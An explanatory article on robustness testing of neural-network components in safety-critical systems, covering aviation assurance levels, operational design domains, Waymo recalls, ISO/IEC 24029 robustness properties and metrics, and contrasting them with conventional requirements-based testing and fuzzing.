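# Robustness testing of AI in safety-critical software, and how it differs from conventional software testing

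## Safety-critical software and learned components

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It runs aircraft flight controls, car brakes, railway signals, infusion pumps and the shutdown systems of chemical plants. For most of its history, people wrote all of it by hand from written requirements, and testing methods developed around that practice. Engineers now use machine learning to build some parts, such as camera systems that detect pedestrians or find a runway in haze. These parts are called learned components because their behaviour comes from training on data, and they are usually neural networks. Robustness testing of a learned component measures whether it still performs acceptably in difficult conditions, such as fog, a dirty lens, an unfamiliar object or deliberate tampering with its input.

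### Requirements, tests and assurance levels

Conventional practice relies on verification, which checks whether the software meets its requirements, and validation, which checks whether those requirements are the right ones. Software can meet its requirements even when they are wrong. For example, a hypothetical requirement might say that a car must brake for any object in the lane with a solid face of at least 20 by 20 centimetres. Even if programmers implement this correctly and testers confirm that they did, the car will still drive into a chain across a driveway, because a chain has no such face. The mistake is in the requirement, and people will find it only if they try the car in real driveways or if someone who knows driveways reads the requirement.

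Engineers usually draw the development process as a V. The left arm runs down from a hazard analysis, through system requirements, software requirements and design, to the code at the bottom. The right arm climbs through tests of single functions, then of functions working together, then of the complete software on its own hardware, and finally of the finished car or aircraft. Each set of tests checks the work against the document at the same height on the left. An auditor should be able to pick any line of code, find the requirement that calls for it, and find the test that exercises it. Auditors report code with no requirement behind it as a problem, even if it does no visible harm.

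How much of this work a developer must do depends on the damage a failure could cause. That is the idea of an assurance level. Civil aviation has five, the design assurance levels (DAL) A to E:

| Level | Worst effect if the software fails |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to losing control of the situation |
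| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, a much higher workload for the crew, possibly injuries |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or some extra work |
| E | No effect on safety |

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a developer must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Cars have a similar scale (ASIL, on which D is the strictest level and A the least strict), and so does general industry (SIL). Regulators also limit how often each class of failure may occur, but the level itself describes how rigorously the software was developed, not how often it fails.

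Aviation has begun using learned components at the less critical levels of this scale. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a trial between the US aviation regulator, the FAA, and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. Because the pilot makes the decision, the function is rated only DAL D, so the FAA and Collins could work out what evidence is needed to certify a neural network at little risk to anyone. EASA, the European regulator, will not initially accept learned components at levels A or B.

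The reason for this caution goes back to the V-model. Current aviation standards, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, assume that engineers state a system's behaviour explicitly, can trace it, and can verify it with deterministic tests. But people use machine learning largely where they cannot state the behaviour. For example, nobody has managed to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Training examples take the place of the missing specification, and at the bottom of the V an auditor finds several million learned parameters instead of readable code.

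### Training, freezing and running a network

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. Numbers go in (for a camera, the brightness of each pixel). The formula multiplies them by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative sums with zero, and repeats this through many layers until a few numbers come out. In a classifier each of these final numbers is a score for one possible answer, such as "clear road", "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Nobody chooses the weights by hand. The usual procedure goes like this:

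1. People collect examples, say a million road images, and attach the right answer (the label) to each. They put part of the collection aside as the test set. The rest is the training set.
2. A program fills the weights with random values, runs a batch of training images through the formula and computes the loss, a number for how far the outputs lie from the labels.
3. For every weight, the program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.
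4. It repeats the second and third steps many thousands of times, until the loss hardly falls any more.
5. Engineers freeze the weights and transfer the network to the computer on board, where it turns each new image into an output by the same fixed arithmetic.

In symbols, if $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's output for image $x_i$ under weights $w$, $y_i$ is the label, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch, then training looks for weights that make the average penalty small:

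$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $\eta$ sets the size of each shift. The average runs over the training set and over nothing else.

Engineers freeze a network before it enters service because test results might no longer apply if it kept changing. The FAA therefore separates "learned" systems from "learning" ones and will begin with the former. The network also needs a separate check after it is transferred to the on-board computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers train on powerful machines with tools that may not suit an aircraft's embedded hardware, and that the move can introduce subtle discrepancies. They also stress that the deployed network is neither random nor unpredictable, since it generally treats similar inputs consistently, although later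 sections cover inputs that differ very slightly and get different answers. However, no document specifies what the network should return for an input that nobody has tried.

Engineers run the frozen network on a test set of images that played no part in training and count the right answers. A score of 99 per cent is a fair estimate of accuracy only on new images gathered in the same way. The test set is often a random sample of the original collection, so it has the same gaps. If the recording cars drove only in Arizona in the dry months, neither the training set nor the test set contains snow, and the score does not measure how well the network handles snow. The test set also shares the collection's accidental regularities. If every gate in the collection has red and white stripes, a network that responds to stripes will score perfectly on gates in both training and testing, but may miss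 a plain steel gate.

(One trap in the vocabulary: machine-learning engineers often keep a third portion of the data, the "validation set", for choosing between versions of a network during development. It has little to do with validation in the safety engineer's sense.)

### The operational design domain

Before a test score can support a safety claim, someone has to write down the conditions the claim covers. This description is called the operational design domain, or ODD. For a robotaxi, it may list the cities, road types, speeds, hours and weather in which the car may drive itself. For an aircraft function, it may list altitudes, speeds and visibility. Collins included an ODD in the paper that opened its case at the FAA. Testers can sample conditions from an ODD, and operators can use it as a limit to keep the system out of conditions it handles badly.

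Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, restricted its system's operating conditions in April 2026, according to a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). On 20 April an unoccupied Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The system detected the water and slowed the car, but drove on. That same day Waymo changed the system's "approved scope of operation", effectively its operational design domain (ODD), to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It applied the change to all 3,791 vehicles through weather-related controls and map changes while it worked on a final remedy.

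An operational design domain (ODD) can exclude conditions such as floods or snow, but it cannot list every object that might be in a city street. A car whose ODD includes city streets will encounter gates, fallen branches and people in costume without leaving that domain.

### Rare conditions and silent failure

Unusual conditions would matter less if a network's errors were spread evenly, or if they announced themselves. There are reasons to expect neither.

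The situations that demand most of a safety function are rare in the data. A fleet that records its ordinary driving will mostly record uneventful driving. Because training minimises an average, rare cases also have little effect on the network's weights unless engineers deliberately make them count for more. A hundred images of chains in a training set of a million are only one ten-thousandth of the examples. The test score is also an average, so it can hide failures on rare cases. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images includes 20 in dense fog, and a network gets 9,930 of the 9,980 ordinary images right and all 20 foggy ones wrong. It scores 99.3 per cent, and would score only 99.5 per cent if it got every foggy image right. Yet difficult conditions are often the reason for using machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues name perception in degraded visibility among the problems that draw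 aviation towards it.

The other difficulty is that a network returns a normal-looking output for any input of the right size. Most classifiers turn their final scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into percentages by the rule

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

which yields positive numbers that add up to 100 per cent, whatever the picture shows. Suppose a network knows only "clear road", "vehicle" and "pedestrian", and the camera delivers an image of a chain across the lane. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 would come out as 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent, a confident report of a clear road. A photograph of static or of the inside of a lens cap would also produce three tidy percentages. Networks that list the objects in a scene have the same weakness in another form, since a missed object leaves an empty list, and an empty list is also the correct output for an empty road.

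Conventional programs can also be wrong without warning, for example because of a mistyped constant. But programmers can usually specify which inputs are valid, and can write a line of code that rejects an altitude of minus 40,000 feet. They cannot write a comparable line to reject "an image unlike the training images". Engineers can add a runtime monitor, a separate check on the component during operation, but the network does not include one. A silent failure therefore tends to be discovered later, sometimes in a collision.

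### The Waymo barrier recall

On 13 May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into the fifth generation of Waymo's automated driving system. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, with no injuries. Cars had run into gates and chains, hit parked vehicles, or apparently disobeyed traffic controls. Ten days later NHTSA sent Waymo a letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), in which it added nine more reports and said that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Situations that were hard for the system may therefore have looked easy to a person.

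Waymo filed its recall a year after that, on 12 May 2025. The recall covered all 1,212 vehicles that were capable of driverless operation and ran fifth-generation software older than the 7 November 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). NHTSA had asked about seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency of nine more with similar barriers between February and December 2024. None of the sixteen collisions caused injuries. Government Technology's *After Minor Barrier Crashes, Waymo Recalled 1,200 Robotaxis* (2025) describes them as low-speed, but the filing gives no speeds. The filing also doesn't give the number of barriers the cars encountered and avoided, so it can't be used to calculate how often they failed to avoid one.

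The filing's field for the cause contains "NR", for "not reported". Waymo addressed the cause only in its description of the defect, where it attributed the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded to the detection. The first is a fault in perception, which in a robotaxi is typically handled by neural networks. In the second, the system detected the barrier and drove into it anyway, much as the car in April 2026 detected the flood and kept going. Waymo did not state in the filing how many of the sixteen collisions involved each fault, so it would be wrong to count them all as failures of a learned component.

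The remedy was a software update that Waymo deployed months before the recall. Waymo had identified such barriers as a weakness and was working on updates before NHTSA began its investigation. The November 2024 release reached the whole fleet by 26 December. Waymo says it significantly reduced the likelihood of these collisions, but the filing contains no figure. The company's Safety Board decided on the recall on 1 May 2025 to meet its reporting obligations, when every car already had the update. NHTSA closed its investigation that July, and The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) lists the barrier recall among the agency's reasons.

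In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, and on 18 May seven more, in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between the cones marking off closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too high a priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. All its driverless cars had updated software by 29 June. But in November three of its robotaxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo filed a further recall over closed freeway lanes on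 19 November, with the remedy still unfinished, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). It reported no collisions or injuries from the events behind this recall. The California department will consider lifting the ban once Waymo supplies evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

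## What robustness means and how to express it as a measurement

In conventional software, robustness means the degree to which a program works correctly despite invalid inputs, such as a negative speed from a broken sensor, or stressful conditions, such as an overloaded processor. This definition suits programs whose requirements state which inputs are valid and what the correct response is. It suits learned components less well because they can fail on valid inputs. For example, a photograph of a foggy road is valid if it has the right size and format and every pixel has a permitted brightness, but a pedestrian detector is likely to fail on this kind of image.

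### Definitions from ISO and EASA

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. The first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". ISO/IEC 22989, the general vocabulary standard for AI, defines it in nearly the same words. According to a note in the 24029 report, the report deals mainly with changes in the input data, but the definition is broad enough to include hardware failure.

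The ISO definition replaces correct function with a level of performance. This is sensible for a component that nobody expects to be right every time, because testers can measure performance over many inputs. The words "any circumstances" are harder to defend. Taken literally, they rule out every camera system, since none detects pedestrians as well in total darkness as in daylight. In practice, ISO/IEC narrows the definition at the first step of an assessment, when testers state how robust the system must be and which properties matter. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that robustness is not a fixed property of a system and that standards for it should depend on context. This seems right, because a detector can perform well in rain and badly in low sun. A claim that it is robust therefore needs to name the conditions.

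EASA's guidance instead uses "stability" for how a component performs on regular inputs and "robustness" for how it performs on adverse ones. Adverse inputs include rare and extreme cases, outliers, data unlike the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has deliberately changed to cause an error. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis wrote for the agency in 2024, compares the two vocabularies. ISO/IEC's definition of robustness covers both regular and adverse inputs because it refers to "any circumstances".

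The difference affects how to interpret a supplier's test results. Suppose a supplier added faint noise to daylight images and the detector's answers did not change. ISO would call this a robustness result, but EASA would call it evidence of stability, and the supplier would still have to show how the detector performs in fog or on an altered image. EASA's wording may change, since it put a third issue of its guidance out for comment until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026).

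Robustness is the ability to keep an acceptable level of performance under challenge conditions. Testers can use this definition only if the conditions and the acceptable level are specified. A challenge condition is a stated departure from easy operating conditions, with a type, such as fog, and a severity, such as visibility of 100 metres. The term "stability" is best reserved for the narrower property that small changes to the input leave the output unchanged or nearly so, which is close to ISO's technical use of the word.

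### Accuracy, generalisation, reliability and security

Accuracy is a score, usually for typical conditions. Robustness concerns what happens to that score as conditions get worse, so testers have to measure performance before they can measure robustness. The same figures can serve both purposes, and a draft of part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), distinguishes the two by the purpose of the analysis. Comparing a detector's scores with and without glare is performance analysis if the aim is to improve the design, and robustness assessment if the aim is to find out whether the detector withstands glare.

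Generalisation is the ability to perform well on data not used in training. A network that has only memorised its training images generalises badly, even to new images taken in sunny weather. But a network can generalise well to an ordinary test set without having been exposed to images of fog. The terms "generalisation" and "robustness" overlap when data differ statistically from the training data, which is known as distribution shift. Some researchers call good performance on such data "out-of-distribution generalisation", whereas ISO/IEC calls it "distribution-shift robustness".

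Reliability describes how consistently a system works in use, so it depends on where and how often people use it. A robotaxi whose sensors don't work in snow might be reliable in Phoenix but unreliable in Oslo. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, lists robustness as one component of reliability.

Security is protection against people who intend harm. It overlaps with robustness when an attacker manipulates the input, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. Some attacks don't involve robustness, such as stealing a network's weights, which doesn't change how the network performs. Robustness also covers conditions that no attacker causes, such as fog that obscures a car's view of the road. Lawmakers sometimes treat the two subjects together. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, puts its duties on both for high-risk systems in a single article. *Robustness and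 Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the Act's duties on both subjects.

### The four properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2

The second part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), lists four robustness properties that engineers can state precisely enough to prove or disprove. ISO/IEC does not claim the list is complete.

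**Stability** means that the output stays the same while the input varies within a stated set. If $f(x)$ is the network's decision on an image $x$, and $D(x)$ is a set of altered versions of that image, the requirement is

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ in } D(x).$$

A stability requirement might state that a network that recognises a car in a photograph should still recognise it after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Engineers can also look for the largest set of changes that does not change the network's decision. A stability requirement makes sense only where the right answer stays the same, and ISO/IEC advises against using one for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the input should produce different results.

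The rotation example is a local property because it concerns one photograph, and proving it establishes nothing about any other photograph. A global property holds for every valid input. Engineers can write one down when each input number has a meaning, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance network, whose inputs include quantities with sensible ranges, such as distance and speed. Defining which combinations of a million pixel values count as a road is much harder. According to EASA's MLEAP report, most of the properties that engineers can verify today are local.

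**Sensitivity** is about how far the output moves, which makes it useful for networks that return a quantity. Take a hypothetical network $g$ that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. Engineers might require that a change in brightness of up to 10 per cent shifts the estimate by no more than half a metre:

$$|g(x') - g(x)| \le 0.5 \text{ m}.$$

Sometimes a change to the input should change the output. ISO/IEC's draft includes a test of this kind for software that judges the mood of a text. Testers add a cheerful phrase to the end of the text and check that the software's confidence in a positive mood does not fall by more than a set amount.

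**Relevance** concerns which parts of the input most influence the output. Engineers might check that a network identifies vehicles largely from the pixels showing the wheels. The same check could expose a network that finds gates by their stripes. The evidence here depends more on judgement. ISO/IEC accepts that two networks can rely on very different parts of an image and both be acceptable, and that experts may disagree about the results and may need to settle the matter by a vote.

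**Reachability** applies to a network that controls a system over many steps, and requires that the system never enter a dangerous state or that it reach a goal state. In aircraft collision avoidance, the dangerous states are collisions. Each output changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next input, so an error too small to matter in a single test can grow over many steps. Engineers also need a model of how the surroundings respond, such as how the other aircraft may turn, and the result is only as reliable as that model. If the surroundings are partly random, the requirement becomes a limit on the probability of reaching a dangerous state.

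Testing by samples suits some of the four properties better than others. EASA's MLEAP report rates statistical methods as suitable for stability but unsuitable for relevance and reachability. ISO/IEC's draft, however, allows sampling for reachability when the network has few possible outputs and the testers try enough sequences, but it warns that they may still miss the sequence that leads to a failure.

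That draft, dated 8 December 2025, is the statistical counterpart to the second part, which deals with mathematical proof. A catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* lists the third part at stage 40.60, the close of voting, on 28 April 2026. It was not yet a standard at that point, so its text may still change.

### A score for every condition and severity

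Under the draft, developers must first describe the type, variability and intensity of the challenges they expect, and justify the choice. They then set a threshold before the assessment, which prevents them from picking a convenient one afterwards. One method is to measure performance in expected conditions and again in difficult ones, then compare the drop with the threshold.

A table of scores is the natural way to record such results. Let $P(c,s)$ be the component's score in condition $c$ at severity $s$, and let $P_0$, often called clean performance, be its score in easy conditions. We can call the whole table "performance under challenge", although no standard prescribes this name. For a pedestrian detector, the score could be the percentage of pedestrians it finds, with fog as $c$ and a visibility of 200, 100 or 50 metres as $s$. Testers can obtain the scores from real recordings,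 simulations or altered images.

Robustness can also be measured under conditions other than weather. The MLEAP report sorts changes to an image into five levels: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. Sensor noise is a change at the pixel level, and an unfamiliar object, such as a chain across a driveway, is a change at the object level. A familiar object in an odd place, such as a sofa on a motorway, changes the scene. A pedestrian who steps out, turns back and steps out again is an example of a difficult scenario.

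Testers also need to know whether a condition lies inside the operational design domain (ODD). ISO/IEC separates in-domain robustness from robustness outside the domain, and illustrates the difference with a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Background chatter and a poor microphone are in-domain problems, while Austrian German is outside the domain. Testing on Austrian German lets users know what to expect if an Austrian speaks to the product, although it doesn't make it a product for Austria. Similarly, a car whose ODD includes fog must perform acceptably in fog. If the ODD excludes snow, a score for snow is still useful because snow can start during a journey.

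A full table may have hundreds of entries, and people who have to make a decision usually want fewer. Three summaries are common-sense choices. The exposure-weighted average is

$$\bar{P} = \sum_{c,s} w(c,s)\,P(c,s),$$

where $w(c,s)$ is the share of real use that falls under each condition and severity, and the shares add up to one. Together these shares form an operational profile. The worst-condition score is the lowest entry among the conditions that the system has to handle:

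$$P_{\min} = \min_{c,s} P(c,s).$$

The share of clean performance retained is

$$R(c,s) = \frac{P(c,s)}{P_0}.$$

Each summary discards something different, which is easiest to see with numbers.

### An invented pedestrian detector

Suppose a car brakes automatically when a camera network detects a pedestrian in its path. The figures below are invented. "Exposure" is the share of the car's pedestrian encounters that occur in each condition. This can differ a lot from the share of driving time, since fewer people walk in heavy rain at night.

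| Condition | Exposure | Pedestrians detected | Misses per 10,000 pedestrians encountered | Share of all misses | Clean performance retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 95% | 98% | 190 | 73.1% | 100% |
| Fog | 4% | 90% | 40 | 15.4% | 91.8% |
| Night rain | 1% | 70% | 30 | 11.5% | 71.4% |
| All conditions | 100% | 97.4% | 260 | 100% | |

The average follows from the formula:

$$\bar{P} = 0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.04 \times 0.90 + 0.01 \times 0.70 = 0.974.$$

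The average detection rate of 97.4 per cent is barely below the 98 per cent for clear daylight, so a reader who saw only the average would not suspect a problem in night rain. Night rain accounts for 1 per cent of the encounters but about 11.5 per cent of the misses. The miss rate is 30 per cent in night rain and 2 per cent in clear daylight, so a pedestrian is 15 times as likely to go undetected in night rain.

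The average can also mislead engineers about what is worth fixing. If they raised the night-rain score from 70 to 98 per cent, the average would rise to only 97.7 per cent. Raising the daylight score from 98 to 98.3 per cent would have almost the same effect. Both changes would reduce the expected number of misses by about the same amount, but the night-rain improvement matters more to someone who walks home in the rain every night. It may also prevent more harm, since a car needs a longer distance to stop on a wet road. The average is the right figure for estimating how many misses a fleet will produce, provided that the exposures are right, but it is a poor basis for deciding where the car may drive.

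The average depends on where the car drives as well as on its detector. In a rainier city, where fog makes up 12 per cent of encounters and night rain 8 per cent, the same network's average falls to 94.8 per cent. The number of misses doubles, and night rain causes nearly half of them. ISO/IEC illustrates the same effect with a speech system that performs differently on men and women. If developers measured its performance on equal numbers of each, the result will not hold for a group in which 80 per cent of the speakers are men.

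The worst-condition score, 70 per cent, does not depend on how often it rains, so it is a better basis for a limit on use. One test case in the MLEAP report, for software that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, has a requirement of this type. The software must meet an error rate of 10 per cent of words regardless of noise, accent and speed of speech, so a good result on clearly spoken English cannot make up for a bad one on a strong accent.

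But the worst condition depends on how testers divide up the conditions. The 90 per cent for fog is itself an average. If light and dense fog were equally common, it could mean 90 per cent in both, or 99 per cent in light fog and 81 per cent in dense fog. Broad categories can hide a weakness in this way. If testers instead split night rain into ever finer categories, such as night rain with oncoming headlights and a pedestrian in black, they will probably find ever lower scores, and the smallest categories will contain so few pedestrians that luck strongly affects the results. ISO/IEC therefore asks testers to justify any such division.

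A detector might find 93 per cent of pedestrians on dry nights and 94 per cent in daytime rain, but only 70 per cent on rainy nights. Tests of single disturbances can't replace tests of combinations, or vice versa. Under the draft, testers should examine each disturbance separately where they can, and also in meaningful combinations.

### Cases in which the measures mislead

A network that reports "clear road" for every image is perfectly stable, because no change to the input can alter its output. If 1 per cent of the images in each condition contain a pedestrian, the network is right 99 per cent of the time in daylight, in fog and in night rain. Its accuracy does not drop between conditions, so it would meet any threshold for the drop, though it misses every pedestrian. A network that reports a pedestrian in every image would find every pedestrian in all conditions, but it would also stop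 the car on an empty motorway. Stability is therefore worth measuring only in a component that already performs well, and the score has to count both missed pedestrians and false alarms. A full assessment of the invented braking system would need another column for false alarms.

The share of clean performance retained can also rank two useful components in the wrong order. Suppose one detector finds 60 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 57 per cent in fog, while another finds 98 per cent in clear weather and 88 per cent in fog. The weaker detector retains 95 per cent of its clean performance and the stronger one only about 90. With a threshold of five percentage points, the draft's test for performance drops would pass the weaker detector and fail the stronger one, although the stronger one finds far more pedestrians in both conditions. The drop still helps engineers see where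 to look, since fog raises the stronger detector's misses sixfold, from 2 to 12 in every hundred pedestrians. But it doesn't show whether a component is good enough to use, so testers also need a minimum acceptable score in each condition.

In fog so dense that no sensor on the car can penetrate it, it makes little sense to set a target for the percentage of pedestrians detected. The correct response may be to give no answer, so that the car slows down or stops. Under the ISO/IEC draft, a system may achieve robustness by recognising a condition that it cannot handle and passing control to an operator. Testers then measure how accurately it recognises such conditions.

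The table of scores should include refusals, because otherwise a safer component can look worse than a more dangerous one. Imagine 100 pedestrians in very dense fog. One detector always gives an answer, finds 55 of them and silently misses 45. Another refuses to answer in 80 cases, finds 19 pedestrians in the remaining 20 and silently misses one. The first detector finds more pedestrians, but the second is safer if the car can respond to a refusal in time. A component that always refused would have no silent misses, so testers have to report the refusal rate next to the error rate for each condition and set a separate limit for it. A refusal rate of 80 per cent may be acceptable in very dense fog, but in clear daylight it would leave the car unable to drive.

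## Requirements-based tests and conventional robustness tests

Conventional software testers run a program on an input and compare the output with the one its requirement calls for. A single mismatch is a defect that someone has to fix or explain, so testers rarely express results as percentages.

### Testing a door-release function

Take an invented requirement for a train: "The software shall release the doors at 5 km/h or less and hold them closed at any higher speed. If the speed reading is below 0 or above 400 km/h, it shall hold the doors and report a sensor fault." The reading arrives as a whole number of tenths of a km/h, so 5 km/h is 50. A programmer needs three lines:

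1. If the reading is below 0 or above 4,000, hold the doors and report a fault.
2. Otherwise, if the reading is 50 or less, release the doors.
3. Otherwise, hold the doors.

The tester uses the requirement to sort the possible inputs into equivalence classes, where every input in a class calls for the same response. From each class she picks a typical value and the values next to its boundaries, where programmers often write "less than" when they mean "at most".

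| Class | Readings tested | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Below the valid range | −500, −1 | Hold, report fault |
| Stopped or very slow | 0, 30, 50 | Release |
| Moving | 51, 1,200, 4,000 | Hold |
| Above the valid range | 4,001, 9,000 | Hold, report fault |

The expected outputs come directly from the requirement. Each test and each line of code is labelled with the requirement's number. In aviation, developers also break high-level requirements down into low-level ones that are detailed enough to program from, and record the links in both directions, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes. If the programmer had written "less than 50" in the second line, the test at 50 would fail and developers could follow the links to the mistake.

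Ten tests are enough here because many readings run the same instructions. All 3,950 readings in the "moving" class fail the conditions in the first two lines and reach the third, which does the same thing for all of them. A test at 1,200 therefore runs exactly the instructions that would run at 2,750. The tests could still miss a special case that the programmer had left in for a reading of, say, 777, so reviewers also read the code and check which parts of it the tests exercised (structural coverage, discussed in the next section).

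### Invalid inputs, fuzzing and fault injection

The first and last rows of the table are robustness tests in the conventional sense, since they check the response to invalid readings. Testers can also use fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of random or malformed inputs that nobody planned for. An early fuzzing tool, the University of Wisconsin's Fuzz, sent random input to Unix programs and detected crashes and hangs. In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault, such as a flipped bit in memory, and observe how the system responds. Johansson, Suri and Murphy, in *On the Selection of Error Model(s) For OS Robustness Evaluation*, compared flipped bits, data-type errors and fuzzing at the interface between an operating system and its device drivers, and found that testing with flipped bits took the most time.

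Conventional software can also fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost on flight 501 after its inertial navigation software, reused from Ariane 4, failed in the new rocket's different flight conditions. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, cite this loss as a reason to test reused components with exceptional inputs. Their Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University did so on a large scale.

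### The Ballista tests of operating systems

Ballista tested 233 functions of POSIX, a standard set of functions that programs use to get operating system services such as reading a file. Writing separate tests for each function would have taken a lot of work, so Kropp and colleagues wrote test values for each type of data, and 20 types covered all 233 functions. The values for whole numbers included 0, 1, −1 and the largest number the computer could store. The values for files included a file open for reading, an empty file, and a file that the test had deleted after opening it.

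The software then combined these values automatically. The function that reads from a file takes a file, a memory area and a length. Ballista had 13, 15 and 16 values for these inputs, so it ran 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests. The values included valid ones because one error can hide another. On several systems, for example, a request to write zero bytes returned normally whatever was wrong with the other inputs.

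Ballista's test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct, was "doesn't crash, doesn't hang", so it needed no description of what each function should do. The team graded the results on the CRASH scale, which Koopman, Sung and colleagues had defined in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks* to compare five operating systems.

| Grade | What happens | Detected by Ballista? |
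|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole system crashes or hangs | Yes |
| Restart | The program under test hangs | Yes |
| Abort | The program under test stops abnormally | Yes |
| Silent | The function reports no error although it should | No |
| Hindering | The function reports the wrong error | No |

Across ten operating systems, between 42 and 63 per cent of the functions had at least one detected failure. The average share of tests that failed per function ranged from 10 per cent on AIX to 23 per cent on QNX. On Irix, HP-UX and LynxOS, one function could crash the whole system. These rates depend on the test values the team chose. They are useful for comparing systems, but Kropp and colleagues say the rates are not meant to predict failures in normal operation. Shelton, Koopman and Devale later ran more than two million such tests on six versions of Windows, and similar ones on Linux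 (*Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*, 2000).

A pedestrian detector would probably pass a test like this easily, since it returns an answer for any image of the right size. Its dangerous failures resemble Silent failures, which Ballista could not detect because doing so requires knowing what each function should have done.

### Requirements without a condition on pixels

The door function's requirement gives the correct response to every possible reading, but "detect pedestrians" gives no such rule for pixels. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a paper on the main functional-safety standard for cars, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue that people define categories such as "pedestrian" partly by example, so rules can capture them only in part. A partial rule can still be useful. Their example, that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, would let engineers reject some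 false alarms.

A training set is a poor replacement for the missing specification because it covers only the images in it, whereas the door requirement covers every reading. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) estimated how many of the software methods recommended by ISO 26262 remain usable without a specification, weighting each method by the strength of its recommendation. About half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods do. If there is a specification but people cannot interpret the component, 97 per cent of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods. For testing, at least, the missing specification is therefore the bigger loss. These figures rest on the authors' judgement of each method.

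Engineers can still write requirements at a higher level. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example that when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. This requirement specifies a distance and a task, but not how often the detector may fail. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency-braking system, includes rates. Its detector must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy and miss no more than 7 per cent of them within 50 metres. In 99 per cent of sequences of five images, it must also miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

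Testers can check such requirements by scoring the detector over many images, but they learn less from a single result than they would in conventional testing. A detector that misses one pedestrian may still meet its requirement, and finding one pedestrian is little evidence that it will find the next.

### Input classes that the network may not share

In the train door function, the decisions are in the branches of the code, so one test can represent all inputs that take the same path. This reasoning fails for a neural network because its decisions are in the weights. Most images pass through the same instructions (multiply, add, replace negative sums with zero), yet two of them can produce opposite answers, so a test on one photograph cannot represent all photographs.

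Testers can instead define classes in words, such as "pedestrian at 30 to 35 metres in night rain". But the network may not treat all members of a class alike. It could detect a pedestrian at 31 and 34 metres but miss the same person at 32, where a reflection on the wet road falls across the legs. Tests at the borders of the class would not reveal this failure.

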